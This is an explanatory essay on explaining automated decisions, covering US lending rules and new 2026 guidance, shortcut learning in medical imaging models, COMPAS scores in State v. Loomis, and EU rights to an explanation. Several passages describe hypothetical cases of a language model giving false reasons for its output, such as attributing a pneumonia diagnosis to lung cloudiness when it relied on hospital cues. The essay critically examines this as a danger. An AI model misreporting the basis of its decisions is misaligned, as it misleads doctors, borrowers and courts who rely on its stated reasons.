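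The regulation remained in force after the circulars were withdrawn. The CFPB revised Regulation B in April 2026, but the three significant changes described in Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* do not include a change to the duty to give reasons. One of them removed the regulation's support for claims based on a practice's unequal effects where there is no intent to discriminate. The National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* reports that the revised rule took effect on July 21, 2026, while a lawsuit against it continued. An applicant who suspects that a neutral-looking factor hurt her racial group may now find it harder to bring a claim under this law, which makes an accurate statement of the factors more valuable to her.

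In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and two other agencies also issued new principles to replace their guidance on managing the risks of models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and rescinds the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

The OCC partly filled that gap on November 4, 2026, with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that uses the US administration's preferred term for AI. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that examiners may look more closely at real-time credit decisions and may consider whether a bank can explain or trace a system's output. The framework creates no new requirements, but *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring,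 notes that a bank's existing legal obligations still apply when it uses AI.

| Rule or guidance | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regulation B's duty to give specific reasons | In force |
| CFPB circular on complex algorithms | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
| CFPB circular on sample forms | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
| OCC guidance on credit scoring models | Rescinded in April 2026 |
| Joint guidance on model risk | Current, but not enforceable and excludes generative AI |
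| OCC framework for examiners | Current and covers generative AI, but adds no duties |

A bank that uses a language model to deny loans has a binding duty to report the true factors behind a denial, but it has less official advice on how to identify them.

From January 1, 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan and let them correct errors, as Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A customer could use this disclosure to find a late payment recorded by mistake, but a list of everything the model received does not show which items affected its decision.

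### A medical shortcut that failed at another hospital

In medicine, a false reason can conceal a dangerous pattern. Caruana and colleagues (2015) describe models that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. But if a doctor relied on such a prediction to send a patient with asthma home, the patient would lose the care that had made the risk low.

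If the model truthfully cites asthma as a reason for low risk, the doctor will probably notice that something is wrong. If it cites normal blood pressure instead, she has no such warning and may send the patient home. London thinks the model accurately predicted the risk of death under existing care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different purpose. He is right about the prediction, but knowing the true reason would help the doctor discover that mistake before it harmed someone.

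A study of chest x-rays shows how a shortcut can make a model look more accurate than it will be at other hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 images from three US hospital systems to train and test neural networks that detect pneumonia. About 34% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital showed signs of pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health and from Indiana University's network.

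The researchers trained one network on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. The table compares ROC-AUC scores.

| Method and test images | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Network, new images from Mount Sinai and the NIH | 0.931 |
| Sorting those images by hospital alone | 0.861 |
| Network, images from Indiana | 0.815 |

Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gave a high score without any information about a patient's lungs. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the images, so a network could learn to rank them this way. Rudin notes that the pneumonia network also picked up on the word "portable", which appeared on some images and described the x-ray equipment. Such clues are of little use in a hospital with different equipment or patients.

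The researchers then balanced the training data so that pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals. The resulting network performed about as well on images from Indiana as on new images from those two hospitals. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, performance improved on images from the two hospitals but not on images from Indiana. This is good evidence that differences between the hospitals had inflated the original score.

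The networks did not write explanations. If a language model had relied on the same clues but attributed its diagnosis to cloudiness in the lower right lung, a radiologist who saw some cloudiness there would have accepted the explanation and learned nothing about the shortcut. A faithful explanation would have cited the label or the hospital and revealed the problem.

Rudin believes that an interpretable model, or even an explained one, would have exposed the shortcut. That may be too optimistic about explained models, because the explanations can be unfaithful. Zech and colleagues found the drop in performance by testing the network at a third hospital system, as London recommends. Such tests can show that a model fails in a new setting even when its explanations are false. They may not show why it fails, and a hospital that buys the model still has to find out whether it will work with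 its own equipment and patients.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of this debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical tool that lacks an explanation. This distinction is sensible because a radiologist can check an image herself if a tool only flags it for review, but nobody can notice the error if a system sends patients home without a doctor's involvement.

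### Loomis and the secret weights in COMPAS

A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison and five of supervision after he pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The judge cited his high COMPAS risk scores, among other factors. Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process because the company behind COMPAS would not disclose how it calculated them.

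In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he could check his answers to the COMPAS questionnaire and the public records that went into his scores. The court allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to treat them as the deciding factor in whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required reports containing COMPAS scores to carry warnings, including one that the company behind COMPAS kept the weighting of the factors secret.

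Checking the inputs did not tell Loomis how much each one mattered. The parties disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis argued that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state maintained that it only compared him with other men. Although this dispute remained unresolved, the court accepted the use of gender because it made the predictions more accurate. It also found that Loomis had not shown that the sentencing judge relied on gender.

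Judges also need to know which factors a score uses. According to Rudin, COMPAS scores do not depend on the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not know this. A judge who doesn't know might assume the score already reflects a serious offense, and so give the offense too little weight instead of considering it separately.

Secret weights also make clerical errors harder to challenge. If each of 130 entries has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. A defendant may find a mistake in his file, but without the weights he can't show whether it changed his score.

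### What ProPublica's analysis could show

In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS scores from Broward County. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. When the reporters used logistic regression to control for age, gender, criminal history and later offenses, Black defendants were still 45% more likely to receive a higher score.

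Rudin objects that the regression was a separate model, so its dependence on race did not show that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS may use age in a way that the regression did not capture, since the reporters put defendants into three age groups, one of which ran from 25 to 45.

Suppose a tool ignores race and rates everyone under 30, and no one else, as high risk. In the group aged 25 to 45, 60% of Black defendants and 40% of white defendants are under 30. Black defendants in this group are 1.5 times as likely as white defendants to get a high rating, even after the reporters have controlled for age group. Anyone who took this as proof that the tool used race would be wrong.

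Rudin's objection does not affect ProPublica's comparison of error rates. A tool can wrongly rate more Black than white defendants as high risk whether or not it uses race, and ProPublica noted that the COMPAS questionnaire had no question about race. The company behind COMPAS replied that its scores predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Both findings can be true when rearrest rates differ between the groups.

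But the two possible explanations for the gap call for different remedies. If COMPAS used race directly, its designers could remove it. If the gap came from age and criminal history, a court would have to decide whether those factors were fair grounds for a higher score, since police practices can affect a person's record. Anyone can see which factors the three-rule model uses and argue about whether they are fair. A false statement about COMPAS's factors could mislead people in that argument, as the false letter misled the loan applicant.

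### The right to an explanation in the EU

EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Rudin observed that it was unclear whether such explanations had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The EU's Court of Justice partly answered this question on February 27, 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

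The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so a complicated formula would not be enough. If the credit agency claimed that some of the information was a trade secret, it would have to give that information to a regulator or court, which would weigh the agency's interests against the customer's.

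The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a customer how far different data would have changed the result. Given the failures that Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found, a lender that uses a language model should find this counterfactual explanation by running the model again on changed data, not by asking the model to guess.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that a person believes have harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision must be based on a system whose use the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing creditworthiness and, in some cases, the risk of reoffending. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

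The Act's main duties for these uses were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amending law postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter and was also due to apply from August 2026, but it depends on the high-risk classification, so it is uncertain whether a rejected borrower can rely on it before December 2027. She can already use the data protection right that the court interpreted in 2025. Article 86 may help patients less, because the list of uses it covers leaves out many diagnostic systems, which count as high-risk because they are medical devices.
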